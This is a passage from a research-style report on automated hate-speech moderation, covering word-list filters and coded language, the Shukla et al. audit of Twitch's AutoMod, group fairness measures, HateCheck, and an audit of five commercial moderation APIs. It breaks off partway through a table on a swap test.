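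Odağ, Kraj and colleagues (2026), however, found a great deal of explicit antisemitism related to Israel, as well as ambiguous content that was hard to recognise. For *Constructions of Antisemitism on Social Media*, they asked 47 young adults in Germany to save posts on Jewish topics from their feeds for three weeks in 2022, which produced 1,024 threads. Their result depends on a contested definition. They counted calls to boycott Israel and accusations of apartheid as potentially antisemitic, and people who use a narrower definition would reject many of those cases. The Berlin project also uses a broad definition, although its annotators left out comments that had a plausible innocent reading.

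These figures don't give *s* directly, because explicit hate may contain no slur, and an encoded post may contain a swear word that triggers the filter. But if at least half of the antisemitism in a sample is implicit, and some of the rest contains no slur, *s* is probably well below one half.

### Why a longer list helps only partly

Adding more words to the filter's list raises *s* in the formula, because more of the hate then contains a listed word. The 2021 study by Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder gives an idea of how much *s* could rise. They sorted by hand 2,500 abusive posts, 500 from each of five datasets, that contained no word from a large lexicon of abusive words.

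On average, 14.5% of these posts contained openly abusive words that the lexicon lacked, so a longer list could catch them. The share ranged from 7.8% in one dataset to 34.4% in another. If the average held for group B in the example above, the longer list would raise *s* from 0.1 to about 0.23 and the detection rate from 14% to about 26%. The filter would still miss about three quarters of the hate.

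Most of the other posts contained few words that a word list could match. About 15% portrayed a group as criminals or wrongdoers, 12% expressed other stereotypes, and 9% were jokes. The researchers could not identify a type for 24%, often because the post's meaning depended on a link or a picture.

Stereotypes are hard to catch with a word list because they need no special vocabulary. Wiegand's team gives several ways to express the idea that women belong in the kitchen, and one of them, "Get back in the kitchen", does not mention women. Blocking the word "kitchen" would remove many harmless sentences. A stereotype may also sound like praise, such as "Jews are good at making money". Replacing "Jews" with "women" removes the stereotype, so the offence lies in the combination of group and claim. Accusations of crime are easier to filter because they often use verbs like "steal" or "murder",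 but news reports use those verbs too.

A filter that lists whole phrases can flag posts that reject a hateful claim. The same researchers read 50 tweets containing the clause "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that in 76% of them the writer was reporting the claim in order to reject it.

Coded terms, which researchers often call dog whistles, can lower a hateful sentence's toxicity score even though they are specific words or symbols that a filter could look for. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) includes a glossary of 340 of them. The researchers also replaced the slur or group name in hateful sentences with a dog whistle, and Perspective consistently rated the new versions as far less toxic. Mihaljević and Steffen did something similar with 89 openly antisemitic German posts, and common codes substantially lowered the scores. Because the sentences kept their hateful meaning, this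 is fairly direct evidence that the scores depended on the words.

A blocklist of all 340 terms would soon be out of date. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) argues that fixed glossaries age quickly because people keep inventing new codes. Its method searches for unfamiliar terms that appear in similar contexts to known codes, and passes them to human monitors with the posts that contain them. This shortens the time it takes to discover a new code, but the method can only find a code after people have used it for a while.

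Enforcement may speed up the shift to coded language. Israel National News reported that Holocaust denial and distortion fell from 11% of the antisemitic content recorded by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, in 2024 to under 8% in 2025. CyberWell's analysts attribute the drop to both stronger enforcement and a move to coded symbols and emojis, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

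The more serious difficulty is that many code words also have innocent uses. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) presents a dataset of 16,550 dog whistles in context, drawn from Reddit and from records of the US Congress going back to 1900. A list of terms alone could not identify these examples, because the same word can be a dog whistle in one sentence and ordinary English in the next. Some slurs are also ambiguous. For example, one Greek slur for gay men is the everyday word for "sister".

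A study of Google Maps reviews gives a sense of how many false matches to expect. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) looked for coded complaints by Chinese-speaking customers about restaurants and other businesses. These complaints have nothing to do with hate but use similar tricks. The researchers started with a dictionary of 100 coded expressions, searched for reviews that contained them, checked each result by hand and added any new codes they found. They stopped at 184 expressions, when another round turned up nothing new. Fewer than 40% of the roughly 2,350 reviews found through the dictionary and one other clue actually contained coded language. The dictionary was therefore very useful for finding reviews to check by hand, but would have been a poor basis for deleting reviews automatically.

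### What word lists do well

Word lists still have advantages. Comparing a message with a list takes far less computing than running a language model, so even a small site can check every message before it appears. A list needs no training data, and a volunteer moderator can add a new slur in seconds. The same message always gets the same result, and when a user complains, the moderator can see which word caused the block.

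Lists work best against the worst slurs, which have few innocent uses outside quotation and reclaimed speech. When most of the hate against a group contains such a slur, *s* is close to 1 and the filter's overall detection rate is close to *a*. Becker, Ascone and colleagues found a notably high level of antisemitic slurs in Romanian comments on the 7 October attacks, while Polish comments featured more conspiracy theories, so a slur list would probably work better in Romanian than in Polish.

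Lists also have an advantage over many trained classifiers, because slurs mean much the same thing on different sites. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder cite earlier work in which lexicons performed much better than trained classifiers on text from unfamiliar sources. Trained classifiers can learn false associations from their training data, such as a link between football and sexism, which a fixed list of slurs avoids.

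A word list may work best as part of a larger system. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) began with 11,310 English entries that the online dictionary Wiktionary marks as offensive or vulgar, and narrowed them to 3,904 terms that demean a particular group. When their system finds one of these terms in a message, it gives a language model a description of the term's meanings and prompts it to judge whether the use is offensive in context. Separately, the model checks whether the message attacks a group without using a listed term. The system flags the message if either check finds hate.

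The researchers tested the combination of a language model and a vocabulary list on English, French and Greek tweets, and it outperformed the model alone. The list supplied information about rare or new terms that the model might not know, while the model handled words with more than one meaning. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and smaller open models, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the list may add less now.

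## The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch (2016) introduced AutoMod because viewers sometimes read abusive messages before anyone could remove them. AutoMod holds suspect messages for a moderator to review. More than 80% of channels use it, according to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Shukla and colleagues sent it more than 107,000 comments from four public test sets to measure how much hate it catches.

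### Bots in a private channel

The researchers wanted a platform with its own trained classifier, because testing a blocklist would only show how complete the list was. They also needed to send hateful messages without anyone else seeing them. They surveyed the 43 largest platforms that host users' content. Discord's text filter relied on keywords and Reddit needed plug-ins, so they chose Twitch, which also gives a reason for each message it holds.

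The research team ran three bots in streams that only the team could see. One bot posted the comments, and another recorded what an ordinary viewer would see. Whenever AutoMod held a message, the third bot received a notice that listed the suspect words and the category. If the second bot didn't record a message and the third received no notice about it, Twitch had removed the message before it reached AutoMod.

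The team sent about 300,000 messages because they repeated many comments under different settings. Twitch limits how fast a bot can post, and at the reported rate of 0.43 messages a second, one set of bots would need eight days of non-stop posting to send them all. Twitch kept banning the bots, probably because they looked like fraud, so the team had to open 30 developer accounts. The posts also broke Twitch's terms of service, but the team relied on a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, which they understood to protect this kind of research.

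AutoMod covers four categories: discrimination, sexual content, hostility and profanity. The audit used only the discrimination category, which has four filters: disability; misogyny; race, ethnicity and religion; and sex, sexuality and gender. Unless stated otherwise, the researchers set all four filters to the maximum level, 4.

A streamer who switched on every AutoMod category would probably catch more hate than the audit suggests, because the audit left some of them off. The paper includes a screenshot of a moderator's queue in which AutoMod had held four anti-LGBT messages: two for bullying, one for swearing and only one for sexuality.

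### Detection rates on the four test sets

| Test set | What the team sent | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 20,000 posts, a quarter of them hateful | 19% | 9% | 42% |
| DynaHate | About 41,000 entries, 54% hateful | 41% | 41% | 54% |
| ToxiGen | 40,000 machine-written statements, half hateful | 7% | 2% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | About 12,000 posts, half hateful | 6% | 3% | 70% |
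| All four | | 22% | 16% | 56% |

On DynaHate, a dataset designed to be unusually hard, AutoMod flagged 41% of the hateful entries and 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than flagging messages at random. This was its worst result, although the 41% detection rate alone makes it look like its best.

DynaHate also raises the overall detection rate. Going by the sample sizes, roughly three quarters of the hate that AutoMod caught came from DynaHate. AutoMod caught only about 9% of the hate in the other three test sets combined.

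Wrong labels, a known problem with ToxiGen, are unlikely to explain the 7%. Shukla and colleagues kept a statement labelled toxic only if a separate classifier also scored it at least 0.8 out of 1. This should have removed many of the mislabelled statements, along with some of the subtlest hate. Better detection was also possible at the time, since open language models that the team tested on a sample of the same data caught far more.

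SBIC raises a different problem because it includes personal insults, which belong to the hostility category the team had switched off. But leaving out the insults does not improve the results much. On SBIC posts about a group that one of the four filters covers, the matching filter caught 17% to 32%. The detection rate fell further when the team also counted posts that only some annotators had found offensive.

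Some of the messages AutoMod missed may not break Twitch's rules. Most of the stereotypes probably do, because Twitch's *Community Guidelines* forbid content that spreads a recognised negative stereotype about a protected group, or that insinuates its members are criminals or terrorists, whether or not it contains a slur. But Twitch might well allow some of the tweets about white grievance in the Implicit Hate Corpus. Nobody has labelled these test sets by Twitch's rules, so the number of real violations AutoMod missed is uncertain.

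### The strength setting

Turning up AutoMod's strength makes almost no difference to how much implicit hate a streamer can filter out. The team tested the Implicit Hate Corpus at all five settings.

| Setting | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0, no filtering | 0.18% |
| 1, less | 5.31% |
| 2, some | 6.31% |
| 3, more | 6.40% |
| 4, maximum | 6.42% |

AutoMod's strongest setting caught roughly 67 more of the about 6,000 hateful posts than its weakest active setting did. If the settings work like thresholds, most of the hateful posts must have scored too low for even the strongest setting to catch. That fits a filter that looks for particular words, because the corpus contains few slurs or swear words.

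The team compared all five settings only on this corpus, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The setting may matter more in chats with a lot of swearing.

Viewers can also turn on a chat filter that hides messages only from them. The team tested it on 200 SBIC posts, and it hid none of the 100 that AutoMod had let through. Viewers therefore cannot use it to get more protection than AutoMod provides at the streamer's maximum setting.

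### Results by filter and by target group

To compare the filters, the team sorted the hateful messages by type and sent each type with only the matching filter switched on.

| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | Overall | Caught by the pre-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% | 22.0% |
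| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% | 54.8% |

The last column covers messages that Twitch removed before they reached AutoMod. Shukla and colleagues describe it only as the percentage of examples that were pre-filtered. It is presumably a percentage of the messages caught, because it can be far larger than the detection rate.

The researchers' results show that AutoMod flagged 10.6% of hate about disability, less than the 12.3% for race, ethnicity and religion, which their introduction calls the least flagged. The race filter did perform worst on SBIC and DynaHate, but most of the disability messages came from ToxiGen, where AutoMod caught very little hate of any kind.

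The team also measured how specific each filter was, meaning what share of the messages it flagged belonged to its own category. The race filter was the most specific and the misogyny filter the least. This ranking is weak evidence of the filters' quality, because about two thirds of the sorted messages concerned race, ethnicity or religion, and only about 13% concerned women. A filter that flagged messages at random would therefore look about five times as specific if it were labelled the race filter rather than the misogyny filter.

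To compare target groups, the team turned on all four filters at once. They report that AutoMod blocked hate against men, Black people and mentally disabled people more effectively than hate against the other groups.

The result for men is misleading. The "men" group in DynaHate consists of 353 entries about gay, Asian and Black men. Vidgen and colleagues left out hate against men as such, so these entries attack people for their sexuality or race as well as their sex. AutoMod may have been reacting to homophobic and racist slurs, so the result is not evidence that Twitch protects men better than women.

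The favourable result for mentally disabled people is uncertain. The researchers also report that on some datasets, 98% of the hate against this group got through. Only SBIC and ToxiGen treat mental disability as a separate group, and the disability filter caught just 2.9% on ToxiGen, so the 98% almost certainly comes from there. The favourable result must then rest on SBIC, which had 126 posts about mentally disabled people. With so few posts, a detection rate of about 22% would have a margin of error of around plus or minus 7 percentage points.

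The result for Black people is based on much more data, with more than 5,000 messages across the three test sets. But part of that result comes from Twitch's pre-filter, not from AutoMod.

### The hidden pre-filter

The researchers found the pre-filter, Twitch's suspected platform-wide blocklist, by accident. After some messages went missing, they resent a few by hand, and those messages disappeared again. Two forms of the n-word appeared nearly 800 times among the missing messages.

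The pre-filter catches almost no implicit hate. With AutoMod set to 0, only the pre-filter was still running, and it caught 0.18% of the hateful posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus, or about 11 posts.

The team tested whether the pre-filter helps some groups more than others by switching off the race, ethnicity and religion filter, leaving the other three on, and sending hateful messages from SBIC and DynaHate. The pre-filter accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught, 8.6% of the anti-Muslim hate and 6.1% of the anti-Jewish hate.

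These are shares of the messages caught, not detection rates. If Twitch caught 30% of the anti-Black hate in this test, about 11 of those 30 percentage points would have come from the pre-filter. The shares would also change if the race filter were on, because it would catch more messages.

Shukla and colleagues suggest that the blocklist may be biased, covering slurs against Black people better than slurs against other groups. That is plausible, but the same gap could appear if the list were complete and attacks on Black people contained slurs more often. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to send the pre-filter an equal number of slurs against each group and count how many it removed.

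The pre-filter also matters for groups other than Black people. It caught more than half of the messages Twitch detected in the category of sex, sexuality and gender, compared with 1.5% for misogyny. Without the pre-filter, the detection rate for sex, sexuality and gender might have dropped from 17.5% to about 8%, though AutoMod would probably have caught some of the same messages itself.

In a channel that uses AutoMod, a gap in the pre-filter may do little harm, because AutoMod recognises many slurs against other groups. The gap matters more in the minority of channels without AutoMod, where the pre-filter may be the only automatic protection unless the streamer has added a blocklist. If the pre-filter blocks a harmless message, nobody in the channel can correct the mistake, because the message never reaches the queue where moderators can release messages held by AutoMod.

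### What happened when the team added slurs

The clearest evidence that AutoMod relies on slurs comes from a small test of 110 hateful SBIC posts that it had missed. The team checked by hand that none contained a slur, then replaced the neutral name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group and changed nothing else. AutoMod caught all 110 edited posts. For example, it missed a joke implying that Black people are criminals when the joke said "black people", but caught it when a form of the n-word replaced that phrase.

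AutoMod had no misses in 110 attempts, so its true miss rate for such messages is probably below 3%. The design is also strong because each pair of messages differs only in the name for the group. The conclusion holds for the slurs the team chose, which included very well-known ones, but might not hold for rarer slurs.

The test shows that adding a slur is enough to trigger the filter, but not that a message needs a slur to trigger it. Other results suggest that it doesn't. AutoMod caught about 6% of the Implicit Hate Corpus, where slurs are rare, and it held the harmless sentence "All LGBTQ people should live freely". The team did not report a reverse test, in which they would replace the slurs in caught messages with neutral names and count how many AutoMod still caught. That would measure how often AutoMod needs the slur.

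AutoMod was right to block the new versions, which were openly hateful and broke Twitch's rule against hateful slurs, but it should have blocked the originals too.

The team also asked a language model, Llama 3.3, whether the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed contained swear words, and 89.8% did not. They concluded that implicit hate was the main reason for the misses, but the figure is weak evidence for this without the same percentage for the messages AutoMod caught. Suppose AutoMod catches 2,200 of 10,000 hateful messages, and 89.8% of the 7,800 it misses contain no swear words. The table shows two of the many possibilities for the 2,200 it catches.

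| | 89.8% of caught messages lack profanity | 30% of caught messages lack profanity |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, no profanity | 7,004 | 7,004 |
| Missed, with profanity | 796 | 796 |
| Caught, no profanity | 1,976 | 660 |
| Caught, with profanity | 224 | 1,540 |
| Detection rate without profanity | 22% | 9% |
| Detection rate with profanity | 22% | 66% |

Profanity makes no difference in the first case and an enormous difference in the second, and the 89.8% is consistent with both. The swap test makes something like the second case much more likely, but the 89.8% adds little to that evidence. It also doesn't measure implicit hate, since a message can attack a group openly without swearing.

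Nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate entries that AutoMod flagged contained profanity. This suggests that swearing sets off the filter, but the researchers don't report what share of the harmless entries it let through also contained profanity.

The swap test and the Implicit Hate Corpus allow a rough estimate of how much hate AutoMod would catch elsewhere. Suppose it catches every hateful message with a well-known slur and 6% of the rest. It would then catch 53% of the hate in a channel where half of the hateful messages contain such a slur, and about 15% where only a tenth do. The overall detection rate of 22% would mean that about 17% of the hateful test messages contained such a slur. Nobody has published that share for Twitch chat, so the detection rate there could be well above or below 22%.

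### Harmless messages with sensitive words

Twitch allows some words that would otherwise break its rules when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as endearments. To test whether AutoMod follows this policy, the team picked 20 sensitive words and phrases from SBIC, including "gay" and a common insult for women, and had GPT-4o write positive, educational or neutral sentences with them. In one sentence, the speaker tells a relative that they are family whether or not they are gay. In another, the speaker calls for education about the dangers of the terrorist group ISIS.

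AutoMod held 89.5% of these sentences at setting 2 and 98.5% at the maximum. The prompt specified ten sentences per phrase, so these figures are probably 179 and 197 out of 200. The abstract gives 89.5% as the upper limit, although that is the result for the middle setting.

The result shows that some words set off AutoMod almost regardless of context, but not that AutoMod blocks most positive messages about minorities. The researchers chose the 20 phrases by hand and may well have picked ones that AutoMod was likely to react to. By comparison, the harmless half of ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, and AutoMod flagged only 2% of them at its maximum setting.

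The 2% false-positive rate is an average across the 13 groups in ToxiGen, so it could hide a higher rate for one of them. If all of the roughly 400 false positives were about LGBT people, for example, AutoMod would have flagged about a quarter of the harmless statements about that group. Shukla and colleagues do not break down the false positives by group, so their data can't show whether the rate was higher for any of them.

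"Blocked" here means that AutoMod holds the message for a moderator, who can still release it. But on a busy stream, the conversation has moved on by the time a message appears several minutes late, and if no moderator is watching the queue, the message may never appear.

The team also tested AutoMod on altered spellings of 50 sensitive words and phrases. Detection dropped sharply, although AutoMod still recognised most variants of a few very common slurs. Missing altered spellings is a well-known weakness of filters that match words. The swap test used normal spelling, so it shows AutoMod at its best.

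### Test messages and live chat

Hateful remarks in a live chat are often replies to another viewer or to something the streamer has just said. The audit could not measure how well AutoMod handles such remarks because it sent its messages one at a time. To check whether surrounding messages affect AutoMod's decisions, the team sent 100 hateful SBIC posts, then sent them again mixed with 100 harmless ones. AutoMod blocked the same 35 posts both times, and changing the order made no difference.

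This is good evidence that AutoMod judges each message separately. The harmless posts had nothing to do with the hateful ones, however, so the test doesn't completely rule out that AutoMod would react to a real exchange. If it does judge each message separately, it cannot catch a remark that is hateful only as a reply, except by chance. (The 35% is well above the 19% for SBIC as a whole, so these 100 posts were probably not typical.)

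The test sets also differ from what people type on Twitch. Viewers write short messages full of slang and emotes, the small images used in chat. Twitch forbids combinations of emotes that dehumanise a group, but the audit covered only English text.

Hate is probably also much rarer in ordinary chat than in the test sets. If 0.7% of messages were hateful, as in Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of tweets, AutoMod's true-positive and false-positive rates on any of the four test sets would give a precision of about 1% to 2%, rather than 56%. Some hostile channels have far more hate, and AutoMod's flags would be more useful there.

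The audit also left out Smart Detection, an AutoMod feature that learns from the decisions of a channel's moderators and was then in beta. The feature might catch insinuations common in one channel, but only after the moderators had removed enough examples.

### Twitch's response and later changes

Shukla and colleagues sent their findings to Twitch before publication. Their paper mentions no reply, and Twitch does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit.

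Twitch has since changed several of its moderation tools. In 2025 it tested a page where streamers can enter a word or phrase and see whether their current settings would allow, hold or block it, according to Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation*. A streamer could use the page to find out that AutoMod holds the word "gay". The page is less useful for implicit hate, because the streamer would have to think of the insinuations in advance.

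In 2025 Twitch also finished introducing prompts that ask users to reconsider a potentially harmful message before sending it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* (2026) summarises the company's account of them. If the prompts use the same signals as AutoMod, they will rarely appear before a message that expresses hate without a slur.

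*Twitchcon 2026 Recap, Streamer Award Winners, YouTube Hype + GTA VI Streaming Opportunities* (Bussey, November 2026) reported that Twitch was introducing an "Apprentice Mod" role, which lets volunteers do simple tasks such as temporarily suspending a user from chat. More moderators could remove some of the hate that AutoMod misses, but only after viewers have had a chance to read it.

Twitch has signed the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, and at the end of 2025 independent organisations tested how quickly the signatories reviewed reports of such content. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) lists five platforms that received relevant reports, and Twitch is not among them. Even if it had been, the test would have measured how Twitch handles reports from people, not what AutoMod catches.

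None of these changes would by itself alter how AutoMod judges a message. Twitch may have replaced the underlying model without announcing it, and the audit's figures are almost two years old. The audit's code and data are public, so other researchers could repeat the test on the current version.

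## When a filter protects groups unequally

A gap in detection rates, like those in the Twitch audit, is only one way a filter can treat groups unequally. Researchers use four main measures of unequal treatment, and a filter can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the miss rate for each group, the share of hate against that group that the filter lets through. If a filter catches 80% of the hate against women and 60% of the hate against Muslims, its miss rate is 20% for women and twice that for Muslims.

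Researchers also compare false positive rates, which measure how often a filter flags harmless messages about each group. The wrongly flagged messages often come from members of the group, since they have the most reason to mention it. A filter meets the standard called equalized odds if its miss rate and its false positive rate are each the same for every group.

Unlike these two rates, AUC does not depend on the threshold. Calculated separately for each group, it measures how well the filter ranks hateful messages about that group above harmless ones. A swap test changes only the group named in a sentence and measures how much the filter's score changes.

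The imaginary filter below flags messages that score above 50. It receives ten messages about group A, then the same ten with group B's name instead, and scores each group B version 20 points lower.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the hateful messages | 95, 85, 75, 65, 45 | 75, 65, 55, 45, 25 |
| Scores of the harmless messages | 55, 40, 35, 30, 25 | 35, 20, 15, 10, 5 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
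| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| AUC | 96% | 96% |

Subtracting 20 points from every group B score leaves the order of those scores unchanged, so AUC is the same for both groups. But the filter misses twice as much of the hate against group B as against group A. It also never flags a harmless message about group B, so a member of that group who mainly wants to talk without interruption might prefer this filter. A threshold of 30 for messages about group B would make both rates equal across the groups, but the platform would first have to work out which group each message is about.

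A filter that relies on slurs can pass a swap test and still protect groups unequally. The word-based filter in the earlier example caught 50% of the hate against one group and 14% against the other, but it would pass perfectly if it ignored neutral names for groups. Swap tests measure how a filter reacts to a group's name, while miss rates also depend on how people attack each group.

### HateCheck: one sentence, seven groups

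*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an influential early test of this kind, drew on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report hate. It consists of 29 separate tests, including ones for threats, negation and hate phrased as a question.

Most of the 3,728 test messages come from templates such as "I hate [group]". The researchers filled each template with names for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every message. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped every message from that template, so that all seven groups kept the same sentences. Any difference in accuracy between groups must therefore come from the name.

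They tested two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson dataset and the other on the Founta dataset, and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The figures below show each filter's accuracy on 421 sentences per group, counting hateful and harmless sentences together.

| Target group | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
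| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The two BERT models had the same architecture, but the one trained on Davidson was very poor at detecting hate against women, and the one trained on Founta was worst at detecting hate against disabled people. This suggests that the difference came from their training data.

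SiftNinja treated the groups almost equally, but only because it missed nearly all the hate. It caught 9% of the hateful messages in HateCheck. It caught half of those that contained a slur but under 5% of direct threats, so it seems to have worked much like a slur list.

Perspective had the best result, with about 80% accuracy for every group. This is good evidence that in December 2020 the group's name alone rarely changed how it classified blunt sentences, but weaker evidence that it treated groups equally in general. Accuracy only measures whether a message falls on the correct side of the threshold, so a hateful sentence that scored 0.6 about women and 0.9 about gay people would count as caught both times.

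Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the templates also leave out hate that only makes sense against one group, such as misogynistic tropes. Even the test for implicit hate uses crude sentences such as "[group] belong in a zoo". Perspective caught 85% of these, but in 2024 it missed three quarters of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, whose statements are more varied and often subtler.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, and researchers have since used scores for 125 groups to compare language models. Adding names and languages makes swap tests more thorough, but the tests still cannot show whether the hate people write about one group is harder to detect than the hate they write about another.

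### Five moderation APIs in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues measured both. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to moderation APIs from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, and compared results for eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Muslim, LGBT and disabled people, and women. They ran the main test and the swap test twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

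The team treated two of the four test sets, ToxiGen and SBIC, as mostly implicit hate and the other two, Civil Comments and HateXplain, as explicit. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false positive rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% / 7.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% / 39.1% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% |
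| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. When half of a test set is hateful, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. A miss rate of 33.2% and a false positive rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the reported accuracy is 70.3%, which implies a miss rate of about 54%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives the miss rate as 56.0% and lists 33.2% as the false positive rate. OpenAI's service therefore probably missed more than half of the hate in ToxiGen, as Amazon's, Microsoft's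 and Jigsaw's did.

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in the two implicit sets than in either explicit one. Perspective had the largest gap, missing 75.4% of the hate in ToxiGen and 20.9% in Civil Comments. But the miss rates on Civil Comments are probably too low for both Perspective and Amazon's service. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 97.2% for Perspective on that set, close to the figures Jigsaw advertises, but between 70% and 83% on the other three. Amazon's service did so well on Civil Comments that they suspected it had been trained on the data.

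HateXplain produced the highest false positive rate for every service. Its posts were collected using word lists, so many of the harmless ones probably contain words that trigger filters.

### Results by group

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using a variant called pinned AUC. They mixed messages about one group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set, then measured AUC on the mixture. If a filter scores everything about one group too low, as in the example above, the group's own AUC stays the same but its pinned AUC can fall. But the random half is similar for every group, so pinned AUC probably understates the differences between them. Its inventors also later acknowledged problems with it.

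The first figure in each cell is for ToxiGen and the second for Civil Comments. Random scoring would get 50%.

| Target group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 80 / 92 | 75 / 72 | 65 / 70 | 86 / 80 | 85 / 91 |
| Black people | 68 / 86 | 66 / 66 | 66 / 58 | 87 / 73 | 75 / 87 |
| Disabled people | 80 / 96 | 41 / 45 | 68 / 67 | 93 / 83 | 82 / 95 |
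| Women | 86 / 95 | 76 / 61 | 71 / 73 | 82 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| Jews | 77 / 91 | 49 / 58 | 64 / 67 | 86 / 77 | 81 / 93 |
| Latinos | 71 / 95 | 73 / 73 | 57 / 64 | 86 / 87 | 72 / 98 |
| LGBT people | 69 / 85 | 57 / 60 | 49 / 60 | 86 / 72 | 73 / 86 |
| Muslims | 75 / 89 | 50 / 57 | 61 / 63 | 85 / 74 | 86 / 89 |

Averaged across the five services, pinned AUC was lowest for LGBT people among the eight groups on both ToxiGen (67%) and Civil Comments (73%). But on HateXplain, which has results for six of the groups, LGBT people had the highest average, 86%. Perspective's score for Latinos was its lowest for any group on ToxiGen and its highest on Civil Comments, although only 130 of the comments were about Latinos. OpenAI's lowest score on ToxiGen was for women, the group on which most of the other services scored highest.

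The worst-protected group therefore depends on both the service and the test set. Hartmann and colleagues report that women received the most accurate moderation, followed by Black people. The result for women broadly holds, but the averages put Black people second from bottom on both Civil Comments and HateXplain. HateXplain deserves less weight because the sample sizes in the paper contradict each other.

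Miss rates by group would show most directly which groups go unprotected, but the researchers describe them only in words. On ToxiGen and SBIC, most services often missed hate against disabled people. Miss rates were also high for hate against Asian people and Latinos, especially with Microsoft's service. In their abstract, the researchers single out LGBT people instead. Twitch's AutoMod also missed nearly all the hate against mentally disabled people on some of the test sets Shukla and colleagues used.

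Miss rates are high for hate against disabled people, even though Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective each have a pinned AUC of 80% or more for this group on ToxiGen. These services may rank messages about disabled people fairly well but score them too low, so that most of the hate falls below the threshold. If so, lowering the threshold would help disabled people more than a new model would. Publishing the miss rates for each service would make this easy to check.

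### Google's 385 flags

The ToxiGen sample included 400 statements about Jews, 200 hateful and 200 harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of them. At most 200 of those were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless statements, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%.

The service also missed at most 15 of the 200 hateful statements. This low miss rate overstates how well it protected Jews, because the service barely distinguished hate from ordinary statements. Its pinned AUC for the group was 49%.

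The way the team used Google's scores to decide whether a text was hate may partly explain this. Each service returns scores for several categories. Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each test set and used the highest score among them. Their appendix lists 16 categories for Google, including "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons". A harmless sentence about Judaism should get a high score for religion, and one about disability may get a high score for health. If the team chose those categories, it would have counted both sentences as hate.

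The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Google's pinned AUC was lowest for disabled people, Jews and Muslims. The words that raised its scores on harmless text included "tax", "weapon", "Hindu" and "Mormon", most of which fit a listed category better than they fit hatred. The researchers were also puzzled that replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to Google's scores, but a religion category would cover both words.

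In the earlier version of the audit, the team wrote that it could not entirely rule out a mistake of its own, but that the result held when it selected different categories. The explanation is therefore still a guess. A rerun with only Google's "Toxic", "Insult" and "Derogatory" categories would show whether it is right. Until then, the 385 flags are weak evidence about how Google's model scores hate against Jews.

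### The swap test

Different groups face different hate, so a difference in pinned AUC does not prove that a filter reacts to the group itself. For the swap test, Hartmann and colleagues paired each of 34 names for minority groups with a majority counterpart, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from simple templates and another 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

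One template, with scores averaged across the services, shows how the measure works.

| Sentence | Score | Counterpart | Score | Effect of the minority name |
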